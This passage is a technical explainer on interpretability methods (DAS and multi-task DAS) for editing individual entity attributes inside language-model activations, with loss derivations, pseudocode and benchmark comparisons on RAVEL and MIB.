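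An alternative, *dual steering*, considers all final vectors that give the probe the desired reading and selects the one whose token probabilities are closest to the original ones. This choice provably also minimises the change to everything else, provided the probabilities factor into one part for the target concept and another for the rest. The resulting path through activation space is generally curved, so adding a single direction does not reproduce it.

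### Overlapping directions and superposition

Entanglement has at least four possible sources, which limit different kinds of edits. The simplest is that the model reads two attributes along overlapping directions. If this is the only source, an orthogonal swap is subject to the trade-off above, while a non-orthogonal edit can separate the attributes, though this requires a larger change.

Some overlap is unavoidable if a model represents many features, because a space with n dimensions has at most n directions that are all at right angles. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, study it in an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The reconstructed value of feature i is

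ReLU( |w_i|² f_i + the sum over every other feature j of (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i )

Here f_i is the feature's true value, w_i is its direction, b_i is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is the *interference* from the other features. For directions of length one, w_i · w_j is the cosine of the angle between them, as in the two-direction model. If the interference is small, a negative b_i and the ReLU can remove it, so a small overlap may never affect an answer.

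Superposition also limits non-orthogonal edits. If features A, B and C have directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the next, the three directions add up to zero, so an edit that raises A by 1 and leaves B alone must lower C by 1. More generally, if the directions of the other features already span the space, no edit can leave all of them alone, but an edit can still leave a short list of them unchanged. RAVEL checks only five off-target attributes for each city, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Even if each of the 158 countries needs its own direction, those directions take up at most 158 of those dimensions. Superposition alone should therefore seldom stop a non-orthogonal edit from passing RAVEL, and most of the damage would be to facts that RAVEL doesn't test.

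Chance overlap is also small, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Kozlowski and colleagues found many cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, which suggests that something other than crowding makes directions overlap.

### Attributes that go together in the data

Correlation in the training data can cause a subspace that changes one attribute to disturb another. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on which of 10,000 common words appear together in passages from Wikipedia. When the network had to compress strongly, or when training penalised large weights, it gave related words overlapping directions. This overlap let "December" help to reconstruct "Christmas", because the two often occur together. For 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better with the other words present than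 from the word alone.

If later layers of a language model infer an attribute partly from related ones, an edit to that attribute has to overcome evidence from the others. For example, after a swap that changes only the continent of Paris, the activation still encodes that Paris is in France, so a layer that infers the continent partly from the country would still receive evidence for Europe.

Overlap that comes from correlation should also recur when researchers train the same network again. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports a test on small classifiers, ten for each condition, that measured how closely the pattern of cosines between classes agreed across networks. With 30 classes in 10 dimensions, the agreement was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.88 when correlations linked all the classes. Researchers could make the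 same comparison on language models, where an overlap that appears in one training run but not the next is more likely to come from crowding.

Removing such overlap can make scales less accurate and edits weaker. In the study by Kozlowski and colleagues, the cosines between scales correlated at 0.76 with the relationships between the same scales in a survey of people. When they rescaled the space to remove shared variation, the average agreement between the model's word positions and people's ratings fell by about 20%. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the directions for extraversion and openness have a cosine of 0.68, and forcing all the trait directions to be at right angles made steering substantially weaker. Steering adds a vector of a chosen length instead of swapping values, so the formula 1 − cos t doesn't apply exactly, but the edit still loses whatever part of the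 trait lies along the shared direction.

Correlation between the attributes also affects which pairs of entities a researcher tests. The result 1 − cos t assumes that the source and base differ in the same direction on A and B. If the source differs from the base by δ on B, the swap that protects B changes A by 1 − δ cos t. When the attributes are unrelated, δ is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so the edit is too weak for some pairs and too strong for others. When they are correlated, δ is usually positive, so the edit is usually too weak.

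Separation is still possible even when one attribute depends entirely on another, as continent does on country. DAS separated these two in Chaudhary and Geiger's GPT-2 small experiment. They split the data by pair rather than by city between training and testing, so the result is weak evidence about new cities. A perfect edit to one of these attributes also has to create a combination that the model would rarely, if ever, produce by itself, such as France with Asia, which matches no real city.

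### One stored variable with several answers

Two attributes may have no separate directions. If the activation at "Paris" contained only the country, and later layers derived the language from the country, any edit that changed the country would change the language too. In the two-direction model, this corresponds to t = 0, where 1/sin t is infinite. A non-linear edit would not separate them either, because there is only one value to change.

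Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to take two of the 1,000 largest US cities and say where one lies relative to the other, for example north-west. A linear probe trained on the network's city vectors predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). The network's accuracy was 97.9% with the full vectors, 93.2% with only the part that contained the coordinates, and 22.4% with that part removed, which is about what guessing among four quadrants would achieve. Editing a city's east–west coordinate would therefore affect how the network compares it with every other city. For example, an edit that moved a city west of Denver would also change its east–west relation to any other city it passed.

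If two attributes are entangled because the model computes them from a shared stored variable, no featurizer should be able to separate them at that variable. Separation could succeed at a later layer or another token, once the model has computed the individual answers. The entanglement should also be one-sided, so that changing the stored country early would change the language, but changing the computed language later would leave the country alone. Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate, which is consistent with a shared variable but also with two strongly overlapping directions.

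### Non-linear encodings

A model could also keep two attributes separate in a form that no linear subspace captures. Suppose a point's angle around the origin encodes A and its distance from the origin encodes B. If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 2), the correct edit takes the source's angle and keeps the base's distance, which gives (0, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (0, 0), which has no angle, and swapping both gives the source itself. Swapping along any other direction doesn't give (0, 1) either. A non-orthogonal linear edit could produce it for this pair, but no single linear edit works for all pairs.

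A featurizer that converts each point to an angle and a distance would solve the problem exactly. If non-linear encoding causes the entanglement, linear edits should fail across many pairs while a suitable non-linear map succeeds at the same place in the model. That success is informative only if the map is limited in some way, because a very flexible map can make almost any edit appear to work.

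Prieto and colleagues found that a linear read-out of an autoencoder with 800 dimensions recovered the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, but another 4,073 words needed a non-linear read-out. Their autoencoders only reconstruct lists of words, so the proportion of stored information that needs a non-linear read-out could be very different in a language model. For words that need one, the effect of a linear edit would depend on which other words were present, so the same swap could succeed in one sentence and fail in another.

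## How does multi-task distributed alignment search train for both goals?

Researchers can't write down the right subspace for a real model, so they have to search for it. Earlier methods tried different groups of neurons and kept the one whose swap worked best. Distributed alignment search (DAS), from Geiger and colleagues, replaces this trial and error with gradient descent. They compared the two methods on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both mismatched. Swapping the best group of neurons produced the predicted answer 60% of the time, while swapping the best subspaces from DAS did so every time.

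### Training a subspace with DAS

DAS keeps all the language model's weights fixed and trains only W, the matrix whose k rows are the directions to swap. It starts from random directions and repeats three steps:

1. Swap the subspace from a source prompt into a base prompt and let the model answer.
2. Compare the model's prediction with the source entity's value for the target attribute.
3. Adjust W slightly so that the prediction moves closer to that value, keeping its rows orthonormal.

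Step 2 uses the *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Let p(v | x, x′) be the probability of answer v on base prompt x after a swap from source prompt x′. The DAS loss for target attribute A is then

L_Cause(A) = −log p(source entity's value of A | x_A, x′)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the correct answer has a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it has a probability of 0.1. Gradient descent can use this loss because it changes with any small shift in probability, whereas the Cause score changes only when an answer changes.

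The original DAS trains a full n × n rotation and swaps the first k rotated coordinates. Huang and colleagues train only the k rows used in the swap. For k = 128 and n = 4,096, this reduces W from 16.8 million numbers to about 524,000.

### What the DAS loss leaves out

Every base prompt in the DAS loss asks for the target attribute. If the target is the country, no training example asks about the language, so a wrong answer about the language cannot raise the loss. In the two-direction model, swapping along a and replacing the whole vector both change A by 1. The two interventions therefore have the same DAS loss, although the first changes B by cos t and the second changes B by 1.

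This gap comes from the choice of training questions, not from the search procedure. The general DAS objective of Geiger and colleagues compares the edited network with a simple causal model on all base inputs. A causal model for cities could store each attribute in its own variable. Setting the country variable to Japan would then change only the model's answers about the country, so the training data would also include questions about language, labeled with their original answers.

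The name "DAS" covers two kinds of training. Huang and colleagues use it for training on target questions alone. Chaudhary and Geiger use it for training on both goals, by including continent questions in the data for a country edit, with the base city's continent as the label. This may partly explain why their DAS separated country from continent so well in GPT-2 small.

### The multi-task loss

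Huang and colleagues call their version with both goals *multi-task distributed alignment search* (MDAS). For each off-target attribute B, it adds a loss for keeping the base entity's value:

L_Iso(B) = −log p(base entity's value of B | x_B, x′)

L_MDAS(A) = L_Cause(A) + (1/m) × the sum over every B of L_Iso(B)

As before, m is the number of off-target attributes. All the terms depend on the same W, so training has to find one subspace that works for every question. Sun and colleagues write the same idea as a single cross-entropy loss, in which the correct answer comes from the source entity if the question is about the target attribute and from the base entity otherwise.

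In this example, one training step for a country edit uses Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source. To keep the example small, language and continent are the only off-target attributes. The table gives the labels and compares two candidate subspaces using invented probabilities.

| Question about Paris | Label | Subspace 1: probability of label | Subspace 1: loss | Subspace 2: probability of label | Subspace 2: loss |
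|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Language | French | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Continent | Europe | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

DAS uses only the first row, so subspace 1 has the lower loss, 0.11 against 0.36. The MDAS loss is 0.11 + (1.61 + 0.92)/2 = 1.37 for subspace 1 and 0.36 + (0.51 + 0.22)/2 = 0.72 for subspace 2. Gradient descent on the MDAS loss would therefore move W from subspace 1 towards subspace 2, even though this makes "Japan" less likely.

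In outline, the training loop is:

```
keep the language model's weights fixed
W = k random orthonormal directions

repeat over the training data:
    h_source = activation at the entity's last token in the source prompt
    edited(x) = the model's output on x after h_base becomes
                h_base + W'W (h_source - h_base)

    cause = cross_entropy(edited(x_A), source entity's value of A)
    iso   = average over every B of
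            cross_entropy(edited(x_B), base entity's value of B)

    take one gradient step on W to lower (cause + iso)
    make the rows of W orthonormal again
```

Deleting the `iso` term turns this into DAS. After training, the edit is an ordinary subspace swap with a fixed W.

### How much weight isolation gets

The two terms do not need equal weight. A more general loss is

L_Cause(A) + λ × (the average of L_Iso(B) over every B)

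Setting λ = 0 gives DAS, and λ = 1 gives MDAS. With a very large λ, the best subspace leaves the off-target answers unchanged, even if swapping it rarely changes the target.

The two-direction model shows what happens in between. Suppose the two directions are 30 degrees apart, the thresholds for changing an answer are spread evenly, and training finds the single direction that maximises Cause + λ × Iso, a simpler objective than minimising cross-entropy.

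| Weight λ | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 to 13 | 50 to 57 |
| 0.5 | 97 | 19 | 58 |
| 1 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 19 | 97 | 58 |

At λ = 0, several directions reach a Cause of 100, and training does not select the least harmful one. Equal weighting gives the highest average here because the average also weights the two scores equally. A researcher who needs the language to stay the same in nearly every case might prefer the edit at λ = 2, despite its lower average. Huang and colleagues report results only for equal weighting, so their MDAS scores are one point on this curve for each attribute.

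The two terms in the loss can affect training unequally even with equal weights, partly because cross-entropy differs from accuracy. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, but the model still answers wrongly. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the loss by only 0.4 but may make the model answer correctly. If the edited model gets many of one term's answers badly wrong, that term can dominate training without much effect on the scores.

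Averaging over the off-target attributes also weakens the protection for each one, so an edit can score well overall while badly damaging one attribute. A city has five off-target attributes, so each gets a fifth of the target's weight. Suppose that only the language conflicts with the country, again at 30 degrees, and the other four attributes are never disturbed. The best direction in the two-direction model is then a itself, which always transfers the country but keeps the language only 13% of the time. Iso is still 83 because the other four attributes score 100, and the Disentangle score is 91. The halfway direction would keep the language 63% of the time, but its Disentangle score would be only 78.

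The number of training examples of each kind can act as another weight. Sun and colleagues have 3,329 Cause examples and 8,250 Iso examples for longitude, but 34,043 Cause and 7,188 Iso examples for the past tense of verbs. If every example counts equally, Cause has about 0.4 times the weight of Iso for longitude and 4.7 times its weight for past tense. Some researchers set the mix deliberately. *SAEBench* uses equal numbers of Cause and Iso examples, while *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) samples five target questions for every off-target one.

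### Choosing the size of the subspace

The researcher has to choose k, the number of directions, before training. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048, which are 0.8%, 3.1%, 12.5% and 50% of the 4,096 dimensions, and chose among them by Disentangle score.

The paper reports that MDAS can achieve high scores with a subspace of only 4% of the dimensions. That would be about 164 directions, and the nearest size tested was 128. The paper also reports that for most attributes, a larger subspace of, for example, 512 or 2,048 directions scored higher. Both can be true if a small subspace already scores well and a larger one scores better.

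The best k doesn't measure how many dimensions an attribute occupies. If a subspace of 128 directions makes a good edit, adding another 384 need not make the edit worse, as long as later layers don't use the added directions to answer any of the questions. The larger subspace also gives training more directions to choose from. Enlarging the subspace stops working when too few harmless directions are left.

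Across the methods that Huang and colleagues tested, swapping more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. The weights in the loss set an initial balance between the two goals, and selecting the number of dimensions, k, by the Disentangle score then adjusts it.

A larger subspace can also overfit the training data more easily. A k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space has k(n − k) free parameters, which is about 508,000 for k = 128 and 4.2 million for k = 2,048. The Entity split has only 400 training cities, so good results on them would be weak evidence about other cities.

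Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size during training. It puts the rotated coordinates in order and trains a boundary between those to swap and those to leave. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) gives the formula, which for a single subspace is roughly

weight of coordinate i = σ((c − i)/β)

Here c is the boundary, β sets how gradual it is, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With c = 100 and β = 10, the edit takes 99% of coordinate 50 from the source, half of coordinate 100 and 1% of coordinate 150. Because these percentages change smoothly with c, gradient descent can move the boundary. A gradual boundary could also replace the search over k in MDAS, but researchers would still have to decide how much isolation matters.

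### Choosing the layer, and what training costs

Huang and colleagues edit cities at layer 16 of Llama2-7B and the other four entity types at layer 7. When editing a city's country, MDAS could already change the answer fairly often at layer 8, but Iso was only about 0.5 there and rose to 0.8 by layer 16. The best layer for cities was also near the middle in newer models of similar size. Sun and colleagues found it at about layer 15 in Llama3-8B, and Li and colleagues, who edited only the language, found it at layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B.

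Huang and colleagues describe their results in the main text as the highest test scores over all layers, but in the appendix they describe searching for the best settings on development data. If they used the test data to choose the layer, the published scores would be slightly too high for every method.

Training a subspace of 128 directions took about 50 seconds per 1,000 examples on one graphics card (an NVIDIA RTX A6000), and testing took 20 seconds per 1,000. Most of the computation is running a large model and computing gradients back through its later layers. Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't require those gradients, and one pass over 100,000 saved activations took Huang and colleagues about 100 seconds.

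MDAS also needs a separate subspace for each target. RAVEL has 23 attributes, so trying four subspace sizes for each requires 92 training runs at a single layer. Llama3-8B takes up 16 GB of memory, and Sun and colleagues report that MDAS needs another 4.1 GB per attribute. Training all 23 subspaces at once would take about 110 GB in total, though a researcher can train them one at a time.

### The same loss for individual neurons

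The isolation term does not depend on the subspace swap, and Huang and colleagues also add it to differential binary masking (DBM), which selects individual neurons. DBM gives each neuron i a trainable number m_i and sets the neuron's new value to

(1 − s_i) × base value + s_i × source value, where s_i = σ(m_i/T)

T is a temperature that falls during training, from 0.01 to 0.0000001 in the paper's experiments. If m_i = 0.01, s_i rises from 0.73 to almost exactly 1 as T falls. If m_i = −0.01, s_i drops from 0.27 to almost 0. Training can therefore begin with partial swaps, which suit gradient descent, and end with each neuron either swapped or left alone almost entirely.

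MDBM, the multi-task version of DBM, minimises the same sum of cause and isolation losses as MDAS. It trains only 4,096 numbers and has no k to choose. DBM-based training takes about 35 seconds per 1,000 examples. But MDBM can only swap whole neurons, so it cannot separate two attributes that share neurons.

Ordinary DBM usually needs an extra penalty to keep it from selecting too many neurons. MDBM generally worked better without one, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the isolation loss already favouring fewer neurons. In MDAS, however, larger subspaces usually scored higher. This may be because most neurons affect some off-target answer, so each added neuron worsens isolation, whereas a rotation can find directions that affect none of the listed answers.

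Researchers can also train a rotation and a mask together, so that training determines both the directions and how many to use. *SAEBench* combines MDAS and MDBM in this way to estimate the highest possible score.

### Attributes outside the list

MDAS needs a list of attributes to protect, prompts about each one, and the correct answers. The off-target answers can be easy to obtain because the aim is to leave them unchanged, so a researcher could in principle use the unedited model's answers as labels. Writing the prompts is harder to avoid, since someone has to think of each attribute first.

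The loss has terms only for attributes on the list. In RAVEL, a country edit is trained to preserve the continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude of Paris, but not its population, mayor or river. The Iso score uses the same list, so it would not measure damage to those facts either.

Chaudhary and Geiger's experiment suggests how much an edit may change when there are few other attributes to protect. They trained a rotation and a mask together, with only one attribute to protect. In layer 1 of GPT-2 small, the country edit swapped 76% of the rotated dimensions and the continent edit swapped 21%. In layer 5, the country edit swapped 67% and the continent edit swapped 31%.

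In both layers, the two shares add up to almost 100%, as one would expect if the country edit replaced nearly everything about the city except its continent. The shares alone can't establish this, because two edits that swap overlapping sets of directions could produce the same total. If it is true, the edit would probably also change the city's language, and a score based only on country and continent would still be close to perfect. A direct test would be to leave one attribute, such as the time zone, out of training and measure how often the edit changes it.

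## How much causal effect is given up for isolation?

Adding the isolation loss lowered Cause by an average of about 15 points in Llama2-7B. Huang and colleagues trained DAS and MDAS on all 23 attributes in RAVEL and tested the edits on new entities and on new prompts about familiar entities. From DAS to MDAS, Cause fell from 47.7 to 32.5 on new entities and from 63.5 to 48.2 on new prompts, while Iso rose by 23 and 32 points, respectively. The drop in Cause varied by entity type, from nothing for one type to almost the whole effect for another.

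### The price for each type of entity

The last two columns of this table, and the rows for all types, are calculated from the published scores. The trade-off is the number of Cause points lost for each Iso point gained.

| Entity type | New at test | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | MDAS: Cause | MDAS: Iso | Change in average | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | entities | 73.0 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 89.8 | +11.3 | 0.41 |
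| City | prompts | 75.3 | 40.6 | 55.4 | 85.9 | +12.6 | 0.44 |
| Nobel laureate | entities | 36.6 | 74.3 | 34.0 | 87.6 | +5.3 | 0.20 |
| Nobel laureate | prompts | 50.7 | 42.4 | 51.5 | 86.9 | +22.7 | none |
| Verb | entities | 52.3 | 51.3 | 8.8 | 90.2 | −2.3 | 1.12 |
| Verb | prompts | 67.1 | 40.7 | 26.8 | 80.8 | −0.1 | 1.00 |
| Physical object | entities | 38.1 | 84.0 | 33.9 | 88.0 | −0.2 | 1.05 |
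| Physical object | prompts | 65.4 | 77.7 | 61.4 | 85.5 | +1.9 | 0.51 |
| Occupation | entities | 38.7 | 64.9 | 28.5 | 83.4 | +4.2 | 0.55 |
| Occupation | prompts | 59.0 | 54.2 | 45.8 | 75.9 | +4.3 | 0.61 |
| All types | entities | 47.7 | 65.2 | 32.5 | 87.8 | +3.6 | 0.67 |
| All types | prompts | 63.5 | 51.1 | 48.2 | 83.0 | +8.3 | 0.48 |

The natural point of comparison is a loss of one point of Cause for each point of Iso gained. Weakening an edit gives this ratio, without separating any attributes, if the edit moves every attribute the same fraction of the way to the source entity and the thresholds for changing an answer are spread evenly. If MDAS loses less than one point of Cause for each point of Iso gained, it has done more than weaken the edit.

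For cities, MDAS lost 16 to 20 points of Cause and gained 39 to 45 points of Iso, so it separated the attributes to a large extent. On both splits, it lost a little over 0.4 points of Cause for each point of Iso gained.

For Nobel laureates on new prompts, improving isolation did not reduce the causal effect on average. This is clearest for country of birth, where DAS and MDAS both scored 72.8 on Cause, but MDAS raised Iso from 37.1 to 86.6. DAS is not trained to exclude directions that affect only other attributes, so its subspace for country of birth probably contained many of them, which MDAS could drop without weakening the edit. Results for other attributes varied, with Cause falling from 82.3 to 72.0 for the laureate's field and rising from 18.4 to 27.4 for the award year. Huang and colleagues report a single run for each edit, so small differences such as 50.7 against 51.5 mean little.

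Isolation had little room to improve for physical objects, because DAS already left most of their other attributes unchanged. On new objects, cause fell and isolation rose by only about four points each, so the ratio of 1.05 points of cause lost per point of isolation gained is not very informative. The results for occupations resemble those for cities, but with somewhat more cause lost per point of isolation gained.

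Isolation is also not the main reason Cause is low on new entities. For new laureates, MDAS scored 34.0 on Cause, while DAS, which doesn't train for isolation, scored 36.6. Neither method transferred a birth year to a new laureate more than 3% of the time. Averaged over all types, DAS failed to change the target in 52% of cases, and adding the isolation loss raised that failure rate by another 15 points.

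However, the comparison may understate the loss of causal effect. Huang and colleagues chose the subspace size for DAS by its Disentangle score, so some of its edits had already given up Cause for Iso. For the definitions of new verbs, DAS scored 12.0 on Cause, while swapping principal components scored 59.5 but changed nearly everything else about the verb.

### Why MDAS fails on verbs

For new verbs, MDAS almost never changed the target. The unedited model answers about 95% of the verb questions correctly, so an edit that did nothing would average about 47.6. MDAS averaged 49.5, slightly more than that but less than the 51.8 that DAS scored.

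DAS did not separate the attributes of verbs either. Its edit to the past tense scored 92.0 on Cause and 11.9 on Iso, much as replacing the whole verb would. MDAS, which is also trained for isolation, scored 1.2 and 88.4, much as leaving the verb unchanged would. The results for the third-person singular were similar, with Cause falling from 85.8 under DAS to 2.5 under MDAS and Iso rising from 13.6 to 85.4.

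One cause is a failure to generalise. Every verb has its own past tense, so the edit has to transfer a value that never came up in training. Replacing nearly the whole vector can still work, because it doesn't require knowing where the past tense is encoded. An isolating edit needs directions for the past tense in general, and the 300 training verbs may only supply directions that distinguish those verbs. Huang and colleagues' linear classifiers also failed to generalise. They were fully accurate on familiar verbs in new sentences, but on new verbs their accuracy was 3% for definitions and zero for the other three attributes.

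Outside verbs, too, MDAS tends to do better when a classifier can predict the attribute for an unfamiliar entity. Across the 23 attributes, classifier accuracy and MDAS's Cause score, both measured on new entities, have a correlation of about 0.66. The correlation is loose partly because the classifiers used layer 7, while the city edits were at layer 16. For the gender bias of occupations, the classifier was right only 17% of the time, but the edit worked 70% of the time.

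Poor generalisation can't be the whole explanation, because MDAS also did poorly on verbs it had trained on. On new prompts about those verbs, Cause fell from 67.1 to 26.8, a loss of 1.00 points for each point of isolation gained. A verb's identity determines both its past tense and its third-person form. If the model stores only that identity where the edit is made and works out the forms later, no edit there could make it produce "talked" as the past tense and still give "walks" as the third-person form.

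Pronunciation is a partial exception. On new verbs, MDAS scored 25.0 on Cause and 89.5 on Iso, while DAS scored 19.5 and 89.4. The MDAS edit is still weak, but adding the isolation loss did not make it weaker in this case.

### The language of a city

Among edits to city attributes, editing the language on new prompts had the sharpest trade-off. DAS scored 54.0 on Cause and 27.7 on Iso, while MDAS scored 20.0 and 90.3. The average of the two scores was higher with MDAS (55, up from 41), even though its edit worked only one time in five. The harmonic mean fell from 36.6 to 32.7, and the minimum fell from 27.7 to 20.0. Whether MDAS improved this edit therefore depends on how the reader combines the scores.

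The particular test prompts explain part of this result. All seven methods that Huang and colleagues trained scored lower on Cause for language with new prompts than with new cities. Their 90 city prompt templates cover six attributes, so if these are spread evenly, the quarter used for testing has only about four templates for language. With new cities and familiar prompts, the trade-off was milder, as Cause fell from 74.0 to 51.7 and Iso rose from 36.3 to 86.4.

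Li and colleagues found a similar result in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained MDAS to isolate the language of cities, and its accuracy on held-out examples was only 14.3%. This figure probably comes from questions about language, because an edit that did nothing would pass every question about another attribute.

Li and colleagues then looked for groups of cities where the swap worked in both directions. It did for only about 10% of all pairs. The swap worked about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities, but mostly failed among the rest. They conclude that the subspace had collapsed into a few coarse clusters of languages.

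The two successful groups are weak evidence that the subspace carries even those two languages, because an edit that changed nothing would also pass between two cities that share a language. They fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the edit seldom changes the language, which is what the low Cause score in Llama2-7B indicates.

### Does MDAS still win under other ways of scoring?

MDAS has a higher published average than DAS, both on new entities (60.1 to 56.5) and on new prompts (65.6 to 57.3). Cities account for more than half of the lead on new entities, and laureates for more than half of the lead on new prompts. The table below adds the harmonic mean and the minimum, calculated for each attribute and then averaged in the same way as the published score.

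| Way of combining Cause and Iso | New entities: DAS | New entities: MDAS | New prompts: DAS | New prompts: MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 56.5 | 60.1 | 57.3 | 65.6 |
| Harmonic mean | 44.6 | 42.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 |
| Minimum | 35.8 | 32.5 | 43.5 | 47.9 |

On new prompts, MDAS leads on all three measures. On new entities, it leads only on the average. It falls behind on the other two measures because it seldom changes the target for verbs, occupations and physical objects. For cities alone, MDAS leads on every measure, with a minimum of 57.1 compared with 51.3.

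These figures use the same edits as before, whose size Huang and colleagues chose by the average. Choosing by the minimum might have raised both methods' minimums and changed their order. The evidence for MDAS is strong for cities and familiar entities, but weak for new entities of other types.

### What a larger subspace buys

The choice of feature size moves an edit along the same trade-off. Huang and colleagues plotted Cause and Iso for each method at three sizes, from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. Larger features generally scored higher on Cause and lower on Iso.

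This trade-off should appear even without any training. Swapping a random subspace of k of the n dimensions transfers, on average, a fraction k/n of the difference between source and base, whichever attribute a later layer reads. If the thresholds are evenly spread, Cause is then k/n and Iso is 1 − k/n.

| Share of dimensions in a random subspace | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 50 |
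| 12.5% | 12.5 | 87.5 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 50 |

A useful method has to beat this line. A trained subspace does so if it captures much of the target attribute before it captures much of the others. Huang and colleagues found high Disentangle scores for MDAS with about 4% of the dimensions, whereas a random subspace of that size would change almost no answers.

The best size differed between methods in a way that fits this account. Principal components usually scored best at the largest size tested. They are not chosen for any one attribute, so the edit works mainly by replacing a large part of the vector. The adversarial probe (described below), which looks for directions from which a classifier can predict the attribute, usually scored best with only 32 or 128 directions, provided that the classifier was accurate.

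The plotted percentages are not equivalent across methods. One percent of the residual stream is about 41 directions, while one percent of the sparse autoencoder's output is about 164 features, few of which are active for any one city. The curves are therefore better for seeing how each method behaves as its percentage increases than for comparing methods at the same percentage.

### How the other methods divide their scores

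The next table compares all the methods on Llama2-7B. The city scores are for new cities, and the overall averages cover all five entity types.

| Method | Labels used in training | Cities: Cause | Cities: Iso | Overall, new entities | Overall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | none | – | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | none | 42.2 | 35.2 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | none | 23.7 | 81.9 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
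| Adversarial probe | attribute values | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM (neurons) | answers after a swap | 61.0 | 52.6 | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM (neurons) | answers after a swap | 59.9 | 63.8 | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | answers after a swap | 73.0 | 51.3 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | answers after a swap | 57.1 | 89.8 | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Edits with the sparse autoencoder mostly left other attributes alone but didn't change the target attribute either. For new cities, the edit to language scored 91.8 on Iso and 5.0 on Cause, close to what an edit that does nothing would score. The edit to country was an exception, with 70.0 on Cause and 40.4 on Iso. The autoencoder trains without labels, so Huang and colleagues used a linear classifier to select the features for each attribute. A low Cause score could mean that the autoencoder has no feature that controls the attribute, or that the classifier selected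 the wrong ones.

The *adversarial probe* repeatedly trains a classifier to read an attribute, finds the subspace whose removal most reduces the classifier's performance, and uses that subspace as the feature to swap. For cities, it scored about 50 on both tests. This fits the earlier point about steering that the directions from which a probe can read an attribute may be poor directions for changing it.

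DBM and MDBM swap individual neurons, so comparing them shows how much Cause is given up for isolation without a rotation. For new cities, MDBM gained 11.2 points of Iso and lost only 1.1 points of Cause. MDAS gives up more Cause for isolation, but it ends with a better combination of scores. Its Cause score for cities is similar to MDBM's, at 57.1 versus 59.9, and its Iso score is 26 points higher. Rotated directions can evidently separate attributes that share neurons.

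### Results on two newer models

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, repeats part of this test on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, using the continent, country and language of cities. Half of its test pairs are about the target attribute and half are about another, so its accuracy score is in effect an average of Cause and Iso.

DAS in MIB is closer to MDAS than to the DAS in the previous tables, because its training data also include questions about the other attributes.

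The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer.

| Method | Gemma-2: continent | Gemma-2: country | Gemma-2: language | Llama-3.1: continent | Llama-3.1: country | Llama-3.1: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Mask over principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
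| Mask over neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |

The first row comes from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), which swapped random subspaces of the same size as those of DAS. Swapping a random subspace and replacing the whole vector both reach a score of 62 for the continent, so that score doesn't show that a method does better than chance.

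This is probably because many pairs share a value. A small random subspace changes almost nothing, so it passes nearly all of the pairs in which the answer should stay the same, which gives it about 50 points. The remaining 12 points for the continent would come from pairs in which both cities are on the same continent, which would be about a quarter of the pairs that ask about the target. The two cities are seldom in the same country, so the random subspace scores only 51 for the country.

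From this starting point, DAS closes 55 to 61% of the gap to a perfect score for the continent, but only 27 to 33% for the country and the language. The sparse autoencoder's features close none of the gap for the language in Llama-3.1. They beat plain neurons only in Gemma-2, by one point each for the continent and the language. With the 1,000 pairs in the public test set, a score of 70 has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

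A single accuracy also doesn't separate Cause from Iso. A score of 67 could mean 39 on Cause and 95 on Iso, or 54 on Cause and 80 on Iso. MIB's numbers confirm that a trained subspace still falls well short in newer models, but they can't by themselves show how much Cause the edit gave up for isolation.

MIB's scores also can't be compared directly with RAVEL's for Llama2-7B, where MDAS averaged 74 for the country of new cities, because the two benchmarks check different off-target attributes. MIB checks only two, both closely related to the target. RAVEL's average also includes latitude and longitude, which share less with the country's name.

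### Attempts to improve on DAS

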